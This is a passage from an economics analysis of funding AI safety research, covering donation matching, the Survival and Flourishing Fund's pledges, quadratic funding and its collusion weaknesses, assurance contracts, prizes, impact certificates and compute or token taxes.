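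These averages somewhat exaggerate the difference because they leave out people who gave nothing. About 3.5 percent of people donated after receiving the letter announcing the gift, and about 4.2 percent after receiving a letter offering a match, although this difference could be due to chance. Averaged over all the letters sent, people gave roughly €4.60 per letter with the announcement, €4.20 with the smaller match and €3.90 with the larger one, excluding the match itself.

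Huck and Rasul conclude that a charity free to choose how it uses a large gift should announce the gift rather than use it to match donations. If the large donor will give only as a match, the charity should accept. Huck later added an exception in *Why a Lead Gift Often Beats a Match* for donors on low incomes, who are more sensitive to the price of giving. In an experiment with 185,000 people in Kyrgyzstan, matching raised total giving by 37 percent.

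The opera result also bears on whether a large foundation grant drives other donors away. The letter announcing the €60,000 said that it was not enough to fund the whole project. A grant that openly covers only part of the budget may reassure other donors that the work is good, so a large AI safety funder announcing a grant could state how much more the grantee needs.

Giving may also fall after a match ends. *Do Subsidies Increase Charitable Giving in the Long Run?* (Stephan Meier, 2007) reports an experiment that offered matches of 25 or 50 percent to students in Zurich, who could give a set amount or nothing. According to Karlan and List, the 50 percent match made students more likely to give, but in the longer run those who had received a match gave less than those who had not. Perhaps some came to see the subsidised price as normal. Each group had only about 265 students, and a student's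 small regular gift is very different from a large gift to a research group. Still, a match that runs for a few months could look better at its deadline than a year later.

### What the experiments show together

*Revisiting the Price Elasticity of Charitable Giving* (Clochard, Dey and colleagues, 2025, with results revised in July 2026) is the most complete summary, combining 137 estimates from 26 papers. Its main measure is the elasticity of the total that a charity receives, which is the percentage change in that total when the price of giving rises by 1 percent. For matches it averages −2.44, which seems to show that donors respond strongly.

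But this total includes the match money. If donors ignored a one-to-one match, the charity's total would double while the price fell by half, and the elasticity would be −2. Donors' own gifts are a better measure of their behaviour. For matches, the elasticity of own gifts is about −0.36, so a one-to-one match raises them by about 18 percent, close to the result from the civil-liberties letters. The true effect is probably somewhat smaller, because Clochard and colleagues find signs that striking results are more likely to be published. Correcting for this cuts their average for matches and refunds together from about −0.50 to −0.29.

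The same reasoning helps explain why refunds seem to be much less effective, with an elasticity of only −0.73 for the total. Many donors appear to write roughly the same cheque under either scheme, so the subsidy goes to the charity with a match and to the donor with a refund.

An earlier review, *Matching Schemes and Public Goods* (Epperson and Reif, 2017), similarly found that matches mostly raise the total without reducing donors' own gifts. This is compatible with the opera result because the effect of a match depends on what it is compared with. *Subsidizing unit donations* notes that matches often raise donors' own gifts compared with having no subsidy and no large donor. But a foundation that has already decided to give is choosing between a match and an ordinary grant, and the opera experiment is the better guide to that choice.

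### Would the match money have been given anyway?

Critics of matching say that many matches are an illusion because the large donor would have given the money regardless. Karlan and List note that donors themselves may suspect a marketing trick. If a share q of the match money would have gone to the same purpose anyway, the real price of giving is

1/[1 + m(1 − q)]

With a one-to-one match, a donor gives $0.50 for each additional dollar of research funding if all the match money is new, $0.67 if half of it is new, and $1 if none of it is. In the last case, a donor who believes the match doubled their donation is mistaken.

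A matching subsidy can raise total funding for one research group while adding little to the total for the field as a whole, so the answer depends on how broadly the purpose is defined.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's pledges

The clearest example in AI safety comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose largest backer is Jaan Tallinn. Organisations that apply for a grant can ask to receive some of it as a promise to match outside donations. The terms are in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* (the S-Process is the fund's method of choosing grants with expert panels):

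- The applicant proposes the match rate. The fund's examples are 0.25, 1 and 4 dollars for each outside dollar.
- The applicant also chooses how much outside money to aim for, and a deadline at the end of December, March, June or September.
- Donations must arrive after the fund announces the pledge and before the deadline. They cannot come from the funders behind the pledge.
- The fund pays out quarterly, once an organisation has earned at least $10,000 of match money in the quarter.
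- Pledges express a strong intention but are not legally binding.

In one of the fund's examples, an organisation asks for a basic grant of $35,000 and a two-to-one match on up to $50,000 of donations. If the panels recommend $100,000, it gets the $35,000 outright and a pledge of $65,000. It then has to raise $32,500 to collect the whole pledge.

FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, is a real example. The Longterm Wiki, an online database, lists a $200,000 grant and a $719,000 matching pledge from Tallinn in the 2025 round. FAR.AI has also announced more than $30 million from several funders. If a small part of that money arrived during the matching period and FAR.AI had not excluded those funders from the match, it could have collected the whole pledge without finding a new donor.

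The match appears to be real for a particular organisation, which gets nothing from the pledge if it raises nothing. But the unclaimed money is probably not lost to AI safety, since Tallinn can give it to someone else in a later round. If it is eventually split like the fund's 2025 money, with 86 percent going to AI, a donor with a one-to-one match still pays about $0.88 for each extra dollar that goes to AI work as a whole. The pledge therefore matters a good deal to a donor choosing between two safety groups, but very little to one choosing between AI safety and global health.

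The fund's rules also let it match gifts that would have arrived without the pledge. A donation qualifies even if the donor promised it before the pledge existed or never heard of the pledge. These rules are simple to administer, and asking donors about their motives would probably not produce reliable answers. But the sum claimed under these rules is a poor measure of how much extra money the pledge attracted.

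Suppose an organisation would raise $60,000 from outside donors anyway, and the fund is willing to give it $100,000. If the fund makes an ordinary grant and donors don't react, the organisation ends up with $160,000. If the fund instead offers a one-to-one match that raises outside gifts by 18 percent, the organisation gets about $71,000 from donors and the same from the fund, for a total of about $142,000. That is about $18,000 less than with the ordinary grant, but the fund has about $29,000 left. If it gives that to another safety group, the field gets about $11,000 more than it would have with the ordinary grant.

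The fund is more optimistic. It says a $100,000 pledge that attracts another $100,000 has more impact than an ordinary grant of the same size. That is true if the outside money is new. But the outside donors also hear that their $100,000 releases $100,000 from the fund. If both sides take credit for the full $200,000, they count the same money twice.

This optimism affects which organisations get money. The fund's selection formula gives extra weight to applicants who accept a pledge, and more weight at lower match rates, because each pledged dollar then comes with more outside dollars. At a rate of 0.25, an organisation has to raise $400,000 to collect $100,000. But donors still pay $0.80 of each dollar the organisation receives, so that rate gives them the weakest reason to give more. The formula allows for the chance that an organisation won't collect its whole pledge, but the fund describes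 no allowance for gifts that would have come anyway. Without one, the formula favours groups that already have generous donors.

The best defence of the pledges is that they encourage organisations to do more fundraising, since each dollar an organisation raises brings in more than a dollar. By contrast, Andreoni and Payne found that charities cut back on fundraising after a government grant. The letter experiments could not detect a change in fundraising effort, because the researchers fixed the number of letters in advance. In AI safety, where a few staff members may approach a few dozen possible donors in person, the effect on fundraising effort could easily be larger than the effect on any one donor.

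The fund's stated aims, beyond a larger total, include broadening the sources of money, making grantees more independent, and deferring to other donors to some extent on how much each grantee should get. Deferring to other donors makes sense when experts disagree about which research is useful. A donor who knows a project well can steer the fund's money towards it, which an ordinary grant doesn't allow. A pledge can achieve these aims even if it adds little to total spending.

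### Equity gifts from AI company staff

Anthropic's match could eventually be far larger. According to its careers page, as quoted in The Verge's *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity*, Anthropic offers to match employees' donations of shares one to one, on up to 25 percent of an employee's equity grant. In 2022, its job advertisements listed a three-to-one match on up to half of the grant. Those terms still seem to apply to staff who joined and pledged under them.

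Under the old matching terms, an employee with shares worth $4 million could give $2 million and have Anthropic add $6 million, so $8 million would go to charity. Now the same employee can give $1 million and have Anthropic add $1 million, for a total of $2 million. The price of giving, which is the amount the employee gives for each dollar charity receives, has risen from $0.25 to $0.50.

Because the match has a limit, it is also least likely to increase gifts from the most generous employees. Someone who plans to give 10 percent of their shares pays 50 cents of the next dollar donated. Someone who plans to give 40 percent has already passed the limit and pays the whole dollar, so the match gives them no reason to give more.

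Anthropic's own contribution, on the other hand, is probably mostly new money for charity. Without the match, the shares would stay with the company's other owners, most of whom have made no promise to give them away. The main exception is the co-founders, whose pledges cover roughly a tenth of the company. If all the owners bear the cost of the match in proportion to their shares, about a tenth of it comes from money already promised to charity.

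Critics can reasonably object that the match is also a form of pay. The Verge reports that OpenAI used the prospect of donating shares to attract staff. If Anthropic's match helps it hire talented people who want to give, some of them will do capability research, which may raise the risk their donations are meant to reduce. Supporters can reply that people who care about safety may also do useful safety work inside the company, and that they could have earned high salaries at a competitor without a match. Nobody seems to have measured either effect.

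The sums depend heavily on Anthropic's share price. By June 2026 the company was worth $965 billion, according to *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* (Gamboa, 2026). At that value, the co-founders' pledges would be worth about $96 billion if their stakes had not shrunk, compared with the $37.8 billion estimated from the February valuation. Each 1 percent of this that went to safety research would be $960 million, more than half of the traceable outside funding for 2026. But the published terms of the staff match do not restrict it to AI safety, and money that goes to global health or animal welfare may do a great deal of good without adding to safety research.

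A company can also increase giving without a match, by letting staff donate their shares. Staff at a private company often can't transfer their shares without its permission. OpenAI told current and former employees with eligible shares that they could donate them, about 18 months later than promised, according to The Verge's source. Some people who received six-figure equity deals in 2019 could then give away millions of dollars, but OpenAI gave them only a short time to decide.

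## Can quadratic funding, assurance contracts or prizes do better?

A fixed-rate match brings research to the efficient level only if someone knows how much each funder benefits, and funders have reasons to hide this. Quadratic funding, assurance contracts and prizes are meant to work without that knowledge. Quadratic funding works in theory, but it needs reliable identity checks, donors who act independently and a very large matching pool. Assurance contracts suit a shared tool with a fixed price and a few known buyers, and prizes suit results that a judge can check. Trials in AI safety have been small and don't show that these schemes bring in more money than ordinary grants.

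### How quadratic funding works

Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, proposed that a project should receive the square of the sum of the square roots of its gifts:

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Here c₁ is the first person's gift, and F is what the project receives. A sponsor pays the difference between F and the total of the gifts. Ten gifts of 1 yield 100, of which the sponsor pays 90, while a single gift of 10 gets no match.

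Under this formula, one more dollar from donor i brings the project S/√cᵢ more dollars, where cᵢ is the donor's contribution and S is the sum of the square roots of all contributions. Donor i therefore pays √cᵢ/S for each extra dollar of research, and gives until another dollar of research is worth that price to them. The donors' prices add up to 1, so their marginal benefits do too, which is Samuelson's condition for the efficient level of funding. In effect, donors set their own Lindahl prices by choosing how much to give.

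For ten identical funders, quadratic funding gives the same result as a nine-to-one match. It does better when funders benefit unequally. In the earlier example with five keen and five less keen funders, a nine-to-one match raised research to about 129. Under quadratic funding, with a flat tax paying for the match, the keener five each give about 2.02 and the others 0.23. Research comes to 90.5, which is efficient for these funders. Lindahl prices gave 89.0 because they divide the cost differently. The government doesn't need to know which funders are keener, although its taxes pay for 88 percent of the research.

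Quadratic funding, like a fixed-rate match, underfunds research if funders consider the extra tax their own gifts cause, unless an outside philanthropist pays for the match. The proof also assumes that each donor is one real person who acts alone and counts only their own benefit.

### Fake donors, cartels and altruists

Under quadratic funding, a donor who gives a project 1 dollar under each of ten names gets it 100 dollars in total. If the donor also owns the project, 90 dollars of that is profit. Buterin and colleagues accept that quadratic funding can't work without effective identity checks.

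Paying only part of the match makes fraud less profitable but does not stop it. Suppose the sponsor pays a tenth of the full match, and somebody gives 1 dollar to their own project under each of 20 names. The project receives the 20 dollars plus a tenth of the 380-dollar full match, or 58 dollars in total. Buterin and colleagues give the total as 40 because their example leaves out most of the fraudster's own gifts. Under their full formula, a fraudster can profit with only two false names.

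Evidence from crypto organisations suggests that such an attack can be cheap. Some proposals would have these organisations count votes by the square root of each voter's tokens. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) replayed past votes under this rule and found that an attacker on the trading platform Uniswap could match all the honest voting power with about $75,000 spread over many accounts. The attacker would need roughly 4,000 times as much if each token counted equally. The calculation assumes that honest voters don't react, and it concerns votes rather than gifts, but quadratic funding applies the same square root to gifts.

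If the donors are a handful of well-known AI companies, fake names matter less and cartels matter more. Buterin and colleagues argue that a cartel tends to fall apart. In their example, 100 people each put $1,000 into a sham project that receives a tenth of the full match, and each gets back $10,000. A member who secretly gives nothing still gets $9,801 and keeps the $1,000, so everyone is tempted to do the same.

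But this argument depends on the small match. Suppose five companies each put $1 million into a sham project with a full match. The project receives $25 million, or $5 million each. A company that drops out saves $1 million, but its share falls by $1.8 million to $3.2 million, so it does better by staying in. Five companies can also watch each other far more easily than a hundred strangers can.

Quadratic funding pays for too much research when donors are altruistic, as Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) prove in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*. The formula already makes up for the benefit to other people that selfish donors ignore, so donors who care about others count part of that benefit twice. If each of ten identical funders values a dollar of benefit to someone else at 10 cents, research rises from the efficient 90.9 to about 160, and the last dollar spent is worth only 53 cents to the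 group. Since many donors to AI safety appear to be altruists, this is a serious objection to using the formula unchanged.

When the matching pool is fixed, the same effect moves money towards projects with many supporters. Miller and colleagues interviewed eight volunteers who managed funding rounds on Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform for open-source software and other public goods. Six said that quadratic funding favoured the most popular projects too much, and some called it a "popularity contest". One manager said that donors had no time to read every proposal and picked names they recognised.

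Miller and colleagues designed a replacement that gives more weight to agreement between people from different groups. It treats the supporters of each project as a group, and increases a project's match only when people from different groups both give to it. Between late 2023 and the study, 32 of Gitcoin's 38 rounds used this rule, alone or blended with the original, and distributed about $4 million of the $4.5 million total. All eight managers thought it divided the money better, although half worried that it gave people less reason to take part.

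One manager noticed that the new rule also penalises people who reach the same conclusion independently. This could be a particular problem in AI safety. If twenty experts support the same five projects because the evidence for them is good, the rule penalises them much as it would twenty friends doing each other favours.

### When the matching money runs out

In quadratic funding, the match grows roughly with the square of the number of donors. Ten gifts of $1 need a match of $90, a hundred need $9,900, and a thousand need $999,000.

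In *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements*, Pasquini (2020) studied two Gitcoin rounds from late 2020, which lasted 19 and 16 days. In the main categories, the full match exceeded the pool in less than four days. Gitcoin then scaled down every project's match proportionally, so projects spent most of each round competing for a fixed sum. During one round the pool unexpectedly grew by 25 percent, but donors did not give more. The pool was already so far short of the full match that the extra money barely changed how much matching a donation could attract.

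Pasquini also found signs of favour trading. At least 20 percent of the gifts that project teams made to other projects were reciprocated, though some of these teams may have given because they admired each other's work.

A limited match can still be much better than none. If a thousand identical people give without any match, they stop when the next dollar is worth about $1,000 to the group. With a tenth of the full quadratic match, they stop when it is worth about $10. Buterin and colleagues argue that the shortfall is about the same for every project, so the limited money is still divided among projects in roughly the right proportions. Pasquini shows that this isn't exactly true, and that the errors grow as the pool shrinks relative to the full match.

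The trial closest to AI safety was a $200,000 round that Manifund, an online platform for funding charitable projects, announced in August 2024 with money from an anonymous donor. Half was for members of the effective altruism community, who could each claim between $100 and $800 to give away, and the other half was a quadratic match. Participants could give to projects they worked on if they disclosed it. Most of the eligible work was community building, but Manifund's *Long-Term Future Fund* page also shows the round's label on some AI safety projects, including MATS, which trains safety researchers, and an office for safety researchers in Serbia.

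Participants were mostly giving away someone else's money, although they could add their own. The round could therefore show how the formula divides a fixed sum, but it was a poor test of whether the formula leads people to give money they would otherwise keep.

### Letting AI developers choose the projects

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes quadratic funding as part of a government insurance scheme. Developers who train models above a certain compute threshold would have to join. For each training run, they would pay a fee based on the estimated risk of a disaster too large for private insurers to cover.

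The government would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers. To encourage honesty, it would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays more for answers that are more common than the respondents predicted. In theory, honest answers earn the most if enough other people also answer honestly. Developers would still have a reason to understate the risk, because a lower estimate would reduce their fee. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee and making sure most respondents are independent.

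The fees would help pay for safety research. Developers and their research partners would propose projects, developers would give money to the ones they liked, and the government would top up the gifts using the quadratic formula. If five developers each gave $1 million to a project, it would receive $25 million, including $20 million from the government.

The scheme is attractive because the fee gives developers a selfish reason to want safety research, and only they have to coordinate, instead of everyone whom AI might harm. But the formula adds up the benefits to developers, which match the benefit to the public only if the fees reflect the full harm. Developers would also gain from research that made experts less worried without making AI safer, or that improved their products. Trout expects projects to need little vetting, which seems optimistic for a scheme with so few donors and such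 a large match.

Trout recommends defences against fraud and collusion, and accepts that both the survey method and quadratic funding need more testing. The paper correctly cites Pasquini's study as consistent with the theory. But the theory also predicts that matching funds will run out and that projects will trade favours, and Pasquini found signs of both.

### Assurance contracts

An assurance contract collects pledges towards a target and charges nobody if the total falls short. Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter work this way. Donors don't have to fear paying for a project that never happens, but they may still be tempted to let others pay.

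Suppose five developers would each get a benefit of 3 from a shared suite of safety tests that costs 10. Together they value it at 15, but none would buy it alone. An organiser asks each for 2 and will build the suite only if all five sign. A developer that signs gains 1 if the others also sign, and otherwise gets its money back. Signing can't lose a developer money, but one that expects another to refuse has no reason to sign.

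In 1998 the economist Alex Tabarrok proposed a dominant assurance contract, which also pays a bonus to those who pledged if the target is missed. Here the bonus is 0.5. These are the gains for one developer:

| How many of the other four sign | Signs, no bonus on offer | Signs, bonus on offer | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With the bonus, each developer does better by signing, whatever the others do. So all five sign, the organiser builds the suite, and nobody collects a bonus. The organiser could charge each developer 2.4 and keep a profit of 2, because signing would still leave each of them 0.6 better off.

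The result changes if the contract doesn't need everyone. Suppose the organiser asks each developer for 2.5 and builds the suite once four of the five sign. If three others sign, a developer does better by signing, because the suite won't be built otherwise. But if all four others sign, it gains 0.5 by signing and 3 by refusing. The likely outcome is that four pay and one free-rides, though each would prefer to be the free rider. If all five instead decide at random, each with the same probability of signing, that probability is 64 percent in equilibrium, and the suite gets built only about 41 percent of the time.

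Unanimity avoids this free riding but gives every developer a veto. If one developer values the suite at only 1, it refuses, and the organiser loses 2 paying bonuses to the other four while the suite goes unfunded. The organiser therefore needs to know that every developer benefits by more than the price, though not by exactly how much. That seems feasible for five companies that already talk to each other, but not for the general public.

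Buterin and colleagues argue that Tabarrok's result depends on the good being worth nothing until funding reaches an exact point, and that underfunding returns if the good's value rises smoothly with funding. A test suite with a fixed price is fairly close to having such a threshold. Safety research as a whole is much closer to the smooth case, because a research programme with 90 percent of its budget can usually do most of its work. Donors might therefore not believe an organiser who threatened to cancel it over the last 10 percent.

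*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) applies assurance contracts to promises by AI companies to donate much of any extremely large future profit. Each promise would bind only if every competitor had signed, so a company could safely sign if it preferred everyone signing to nobody signing. In the paper's model of an AI race, companies often do prefer this, especially when the race is most dangerous. However, the money could go to any good cause, not only AI safety research, and the model has not been tested in practice.

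The AI Safety Fund shows that large companies can share costs without an assurance contract, but that pooled money needs a reliable organiser. Its first manager, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, and the Frontier Model Forum took over.

Manifund has also run an open call it describes as "Kickstarter for charitable projects". In 2023, about forty individual donors gave $95,000 through it. This is evidence that small donors will support public proposals. It does not show that a refund guarantee prompted them to give, because Manifund's review does not separate gifts that depended on reaching a target from other gifts.

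### Prizes and the risk of failure

A prize shifts the risk that research fails from the funder, who bears it under a grant, to the researcher. Suppose an experiment costs $1 million and has a one-in-four chance of success. A funder can pay the $1 million in advance, or offer a prize of at least $4 million for success. At $4 million, the expected cost is the same, but the prize attracts only teams that can raise $1 million themselves and afford to lose it, which favours AI companies over universities and small nonprofits.

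Competition raises the necessary prize, because a team can succeed and still lose to a rival. If two such teams compete, the prize has to be about $4.6 million for both to enter, and the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 44 percent. Competition is useful if the teams try different methods but wasteful if they do the same work.

A prize also needs a clear definition of success. Success is fairly easy to define for a new way to make a particular model ignore its safeguards, a mathematical proof that a computer can check, or a score on a hidden test. It is much harder to define for evidence that a model has no hidden goals, or for a new theory of how goals form during training. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) suggests large rewards for safety breakthroughs and gives interpretability as an example. It doesn't define such a breakthrough,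 so a funder would have to do that before offering the money.

Small rewards for finding faults, called safety bounties, are easier to define. Seger and colleagues describe an early trial in which OpenAI offered $20,000 in credits for its models to people who found problems with ChatGPT. OpenAI received more than 1,500 submissions, at a cost of only about $13 each, but its own testers already knew about most of the problems. The main benefit was learning which kinds of attack people tried most often.

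### Paying after the fact

A funder can avoid writing rules in advance by waiting to see what researchers achieve and then paying for the work that proved useful. Researchers still need money to start, which investors can provide by buying impact certificates. These are shares in a project, and their holders receive the payment if a funder later rewards the result.

If a project costs $20,000 and has a 40 percent chance of earning a later reward of $50,000, investors who fund it break even on average. The researcher gets paid whether or not the project earns the reward. The investors bear the risk of failure, so they have a reason to choose carefully and help the project succeed.

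In 2023 Manifund raised $45,000 for 34 certificates, compared with about $2 million for ordinary grants. Its first round, with the blogger Scott Alexander as judge, paid $30,000 to 20 forecasting projects. The system worked as planned, but Manifund thought the projects were slightly worse than those in Alexander's earlier round of ordinary grants. It could not tell whether this was because of the certificates or the smaller sums.

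Manifund called the attempt most relevant to AI "kind of a flop". Coefficient Giving was running an AI essay contest with $225,000 in prizes, and Manifund invited entrants to sell shares in their possible winnings. Only five essays got certificates, and none of them won. The essays were already finished when investors arrived, so the investors' money could not have paid for the work.

Manifund found that funders who pay at the end were the hardest people to recruit. This is not surprising, since a funder who pays for finished work gets nothing new from that payment and benefits later only if investors believe it will pay again. For its next large round, Manifund persuaded several funders, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund, to act as possible buyers. But Alexander planned to fund his favorite proposals in advance, which left investors with the rest.

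Groups that pay after the fact also have to decide who judges the work. Optimism, a blockchain network, lets selected voters reward past projects. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) shows that under quadratic voting, two voters with different favourites can both gain by splitting their votes equally between the two projects. Each project then gets about 41 percent more voting power than if each voter had supported only one. Identity checks would not prevent this, because the voters don't need fake accounts to do it.

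The most worrying feature of certificates for AI safety is that their value can't fall below zero. Suppose a project has an equal chance of doing $1 million of good or $2 million of harm, perhaps because its results could also make dangerous systems more capable. On average it does $500,000 of harm. But if a funder later pays half the value of any good it does, investors can expect an average of $250,000, because they pay nothing when it does harm. A funder could refuse to reward projects that looked reckless at the start, but would then need to judge the original risk as well as the result.

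## Should a tax on compute or capital pay for safety research?

A government could fund matches, pooled funds and prizes with a tax. Jones ends the paper on existential risk by asking whether to tax GPUs, the chips that train and run most advanced AI systems, and spend the revenue on safety research. A levy of about 0.2 percent on the investment of four large technology companies would raise as much as all the traceable outside funding for 2026. But a broader tax could raise the same money with less waste. The better reason to tax compute is to discourage dangerous development, but the tax might not do that, because more expensive compute can also make developers less safe.

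### Two jobs for one tax

A tax on AI raises money and discourages people from building or using AI. Gordon and Patel point out in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that these aims conflict. A tax that sharply reduces the use of AI leaves little to tax, and one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI down.

The second aim calls for a Pigouvian tax, which charges people for the harm they do to others. If one more dollar of compute causes 5 cents of expected harm to other people, the right tax is 5 percent. Developers then buy a dollar of compute only if it is worth at least $1.05 to them, which equals its pre-tax price plus the expected harm to others.

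Jones's figures show how hard it is to find the right rate. At $10 million a life, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. If $725 billion of AI investment raises the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000, the expected harm is $34 billion and the right tax is 4.7 percent. If it raises the risk by 1 in 1,000, the right tax is about 470 percent. In Jones's model, the danger does not depend on how much compute developers buy, so the right Pigouvian tax would be zero.

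The right research budget depends on how much another dollar of research lowers the risk. If research could achieve nothing, its budget should be zero, but compute would still be dangerous and the case for taxing it would be at its strongest. If research succeeded completely, the Pigouvian tax would fall to zero, although somebody might still have to pay researchers to keep new systems safe. A government can therefore base the tax on the harm from compute and the research budget on what research achieves, and use general revenue to cover any shortfall.

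Korinek and Lockwood say in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that taxes on harmful activities can make an economy more efficient but raise only limited revenue. Their paper leaves existential risk aside, so it assesses compute taxes only as a source of revenue, not as a way to reduce that risk.

### What the tax could fall on

Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, lists options ranging from a tariff on AI chips to a tax on robotaxis. Four broad tax bases are the most relevant here:

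| Tax base | Who probably bears the cost | How to avoid it | Effect on safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Chip makers, AI companies and their customers | Build data centres abroad | Their compute costs more |
| Computing time | AI companies and their customers | Use data centres abroad | Their compute costs more |
| Model output | Consumers | Run a model privately | Small, if research use is exempt |
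| Capital in general | Owners, and workers if investment falls | Move investment or profits abroad | Small |

The company that pays a tax to the government may not be the one that bears it. A chip maker with few rivals and very high profits might absorb part of a chip tax to avoid losing sales. A cloud company that competes mainly on price would pass most of it on to customers.

Those customers include safety researchers. A research group that spends $5 million a year on compute could buy about $450,000 less of it under a 10 percent tax. The government could refund the tax, but it would then have to decide which computing counts as safety research, and companies would have a reason to label other work as safety research.

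*A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (Albrecht, 2026) asks whether the law would also cover a GPU rendering a video game or a laptop running code. Companies will relabel their computing to escape a narrow definition, while a broad one will end up covering everything with a processor. A tax limited to very large data centres would avoid much of this problem, because there are few of them and they are hard to hide.

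The most detailed recent proposal, from Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) in *Position*, is a tax on tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and produces. Providers would add a percentage to final consumers' bills, and business use would be exempt. The tax is meant to protect public revenue and workers' living standards, not to fund safety research.

Companies could cheat by reporting too few tokens, especially the hidden ones that some models produce while working out an answer. Irwin and colleagues propose three checks:

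- The cloud company that runs the model compares the reported number with its own records.
- If that fails, the tax authority charges a standard amount for that type of model.
- As a last resort, auditors inspect the model's inner workings.

The paper concedes that the first two checks are unsolved technical problems. A company that runs an open model on its own computers is even harder to tax, because nobody bills it for computing. For that case, the paper suggests research into registers of advanced chips.

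A token tax has one clear advantage over a tax on chips. It applies where the customer is, so a company can't escape it by moving its data centre, and countries without AI companies can collect it too. Countries that do so may still face pressure from abroad. The United States threatened European countries with tariffs when they introduced taxes on digital services.

The token tax, however, is a poor way to discourage risky development. It exempts business use, which would include a company's use of AI to build better AI, and it doesn't cover training. A tax on computing time comes closer, and both the European Union's AI Act and an American executive order of 2023 used training compute as a rough guide to a model's risk. But compute is an unstable guide. A developer that finds a way to produce the same output with half the computation would, as Irwin and colleagues note, pay half the tax,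 even though the model is presumably just as dangerous.

Albrecht expects a compute tax in the United States alone to push training to Canada, the Gulf states or wherever else electricity is cheap and taxes are low. Bayesian Investor, a blog that defends a temporary compute tax, replies that data centres take years to move and partly depend on being near their users. This argument is stronger for existing data centres than for new ones, because a company planning its next data centre can choose another country immediately. Relocation costs the government revenue, and it undermines the aim of reducing risk even more, since a disaster that begins abroad could still reach the country that imposed the tax.

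### How much a levy would raise

After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their plans. The figure includes spending outside the United States and covers buildings and power equipment as well as chips, but it leaves out every other AI company, so it is only a rough guide to what one government could tax.

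A 1 percent levy on $725 billion of spending would raise about $7 billion if that spending did not fall, more than four times the traceable outside funding for 2026. Raising 1 percent of US GDP, or about $310 billion, would require a 43 percent levy.

But spending would fall. The table shows the rate needed under three assumptions about the elasticity, which here is the percentage by which investment falls when its price rises by 1 percent:

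| Sum to raise each year | Elasticity 0 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.6 billion (traceable outside funding) | 0.22% | 0.22% | 0.22% |
| $34 billion (Jones's rough figure, spread over ten years) | 4.7% | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| $100 billion | 14% | 16% | 20% |
| $310 billion (1 percent of GDP) | 43% | 75% | Impossible |

With an elasticity of 2, the tax could raise at most about $181 billion, because raising the rate further would lose more revenue by driving away investment than it gained. The elasticity hardly matters for the smaller sums.

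Albrecht argues against a compute tax by quoting Korinek, who has said it would raise too little money to matter much. That objection is fair if the money is meant to support people who lose their jobs to AI, since paying every American $1,000 a month would cost about $4 trillion a year. Safety research needs far less, and the field probably has too few people to spend even $7 billion a year well at first.

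A consumer token tax might have a much smaller base. A 10 percent tax would match the traceable outside funding only if consumers spent $16 billion a year on AI, and would raise $34 billion only if they spent $340 billion a year.

Some American states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax, which is the opposite of taxing compute. TechRadar's *'They seem to have more money than God'* reports that these exemptions cost far more than the states expected. Ohio forecast a loss of $136 million for 2026, but the loss was $1.6 billion, or just over 5 percent of the state's tax revenue. Virginia and Georgia each lost almost $2 billion, and Texas just over $1 billion. Together, these four states' exemptions cost nearly as much as a 1 percent levy on the four companies would raise. Ending them would be simpler than creating a new tax, although the money would go to the states and not to a national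 research budget.

### Does dearer compute make developers safer?

A compute tax raises the cost of both a developer's safety work and its capability research. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models how developers respond.

In the model, developers compete to build a new AI system. Each one buys compute and divides it between performance (Xₚ) and safety (Xₛ). Its performance p and safety s are

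p = B × Xₚ^β

s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive the developer's safety and performance work is. The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more compute, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. The variable s is the odds that the developer doesn't cause a disaster, so s = 9 means nine to one, or a 90 percent chance.

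A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. The winner receives a prize worth 1, but only if nobody causes a disaster. If somebody does, every developer loses d. Each developer chooses how much compute to buy and how to divide it, taking the others' choices as given.

When the developers are identical, dearer compute makes a disaster less likely if and only if

θ > α/β

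The reason is visible in the two formulas. Multiplying both uses of compute by c multiplies safety by c^(α − θβ). If θβ is greater than α, the exponent is negative, so having more of both kinds of compute makes the system less safe. A higher price then helps by shrinking the whole project. If θβ is less than α, safety improves as the project grows, and a higher price takes away some of that improvement. (The paper's introduction states the condition the wrong way round, but the abstract and the algebra agree with the version here.)

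Suppose there are two developers, α and β are both 0.5, and each developer's loss from a disaster is half its gain from winning. Before the tax, each has a 90 percent chance of not causing a disaster, so the chance that neither causes one is 81 percent. In the model, a tax that doubles the price of compute raises this chance to about 82 percent if θ is 1.5, but lowers it to about 79 percent if θ is 0.5. In both cases the developers buy about half as much compute, an elasticity of about 1.

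These are small effects for such a large tax, though different parameters would give different results. The model leaves out how the government spends the revenue. When θ is 0.5, research that made each developer's safety work 19 percent more productive would bring the chance of avoiding disaster back to 81 percent. A tax that makes developers slightly less safe could therefore still be worthwhile if it paid for good research that they used.

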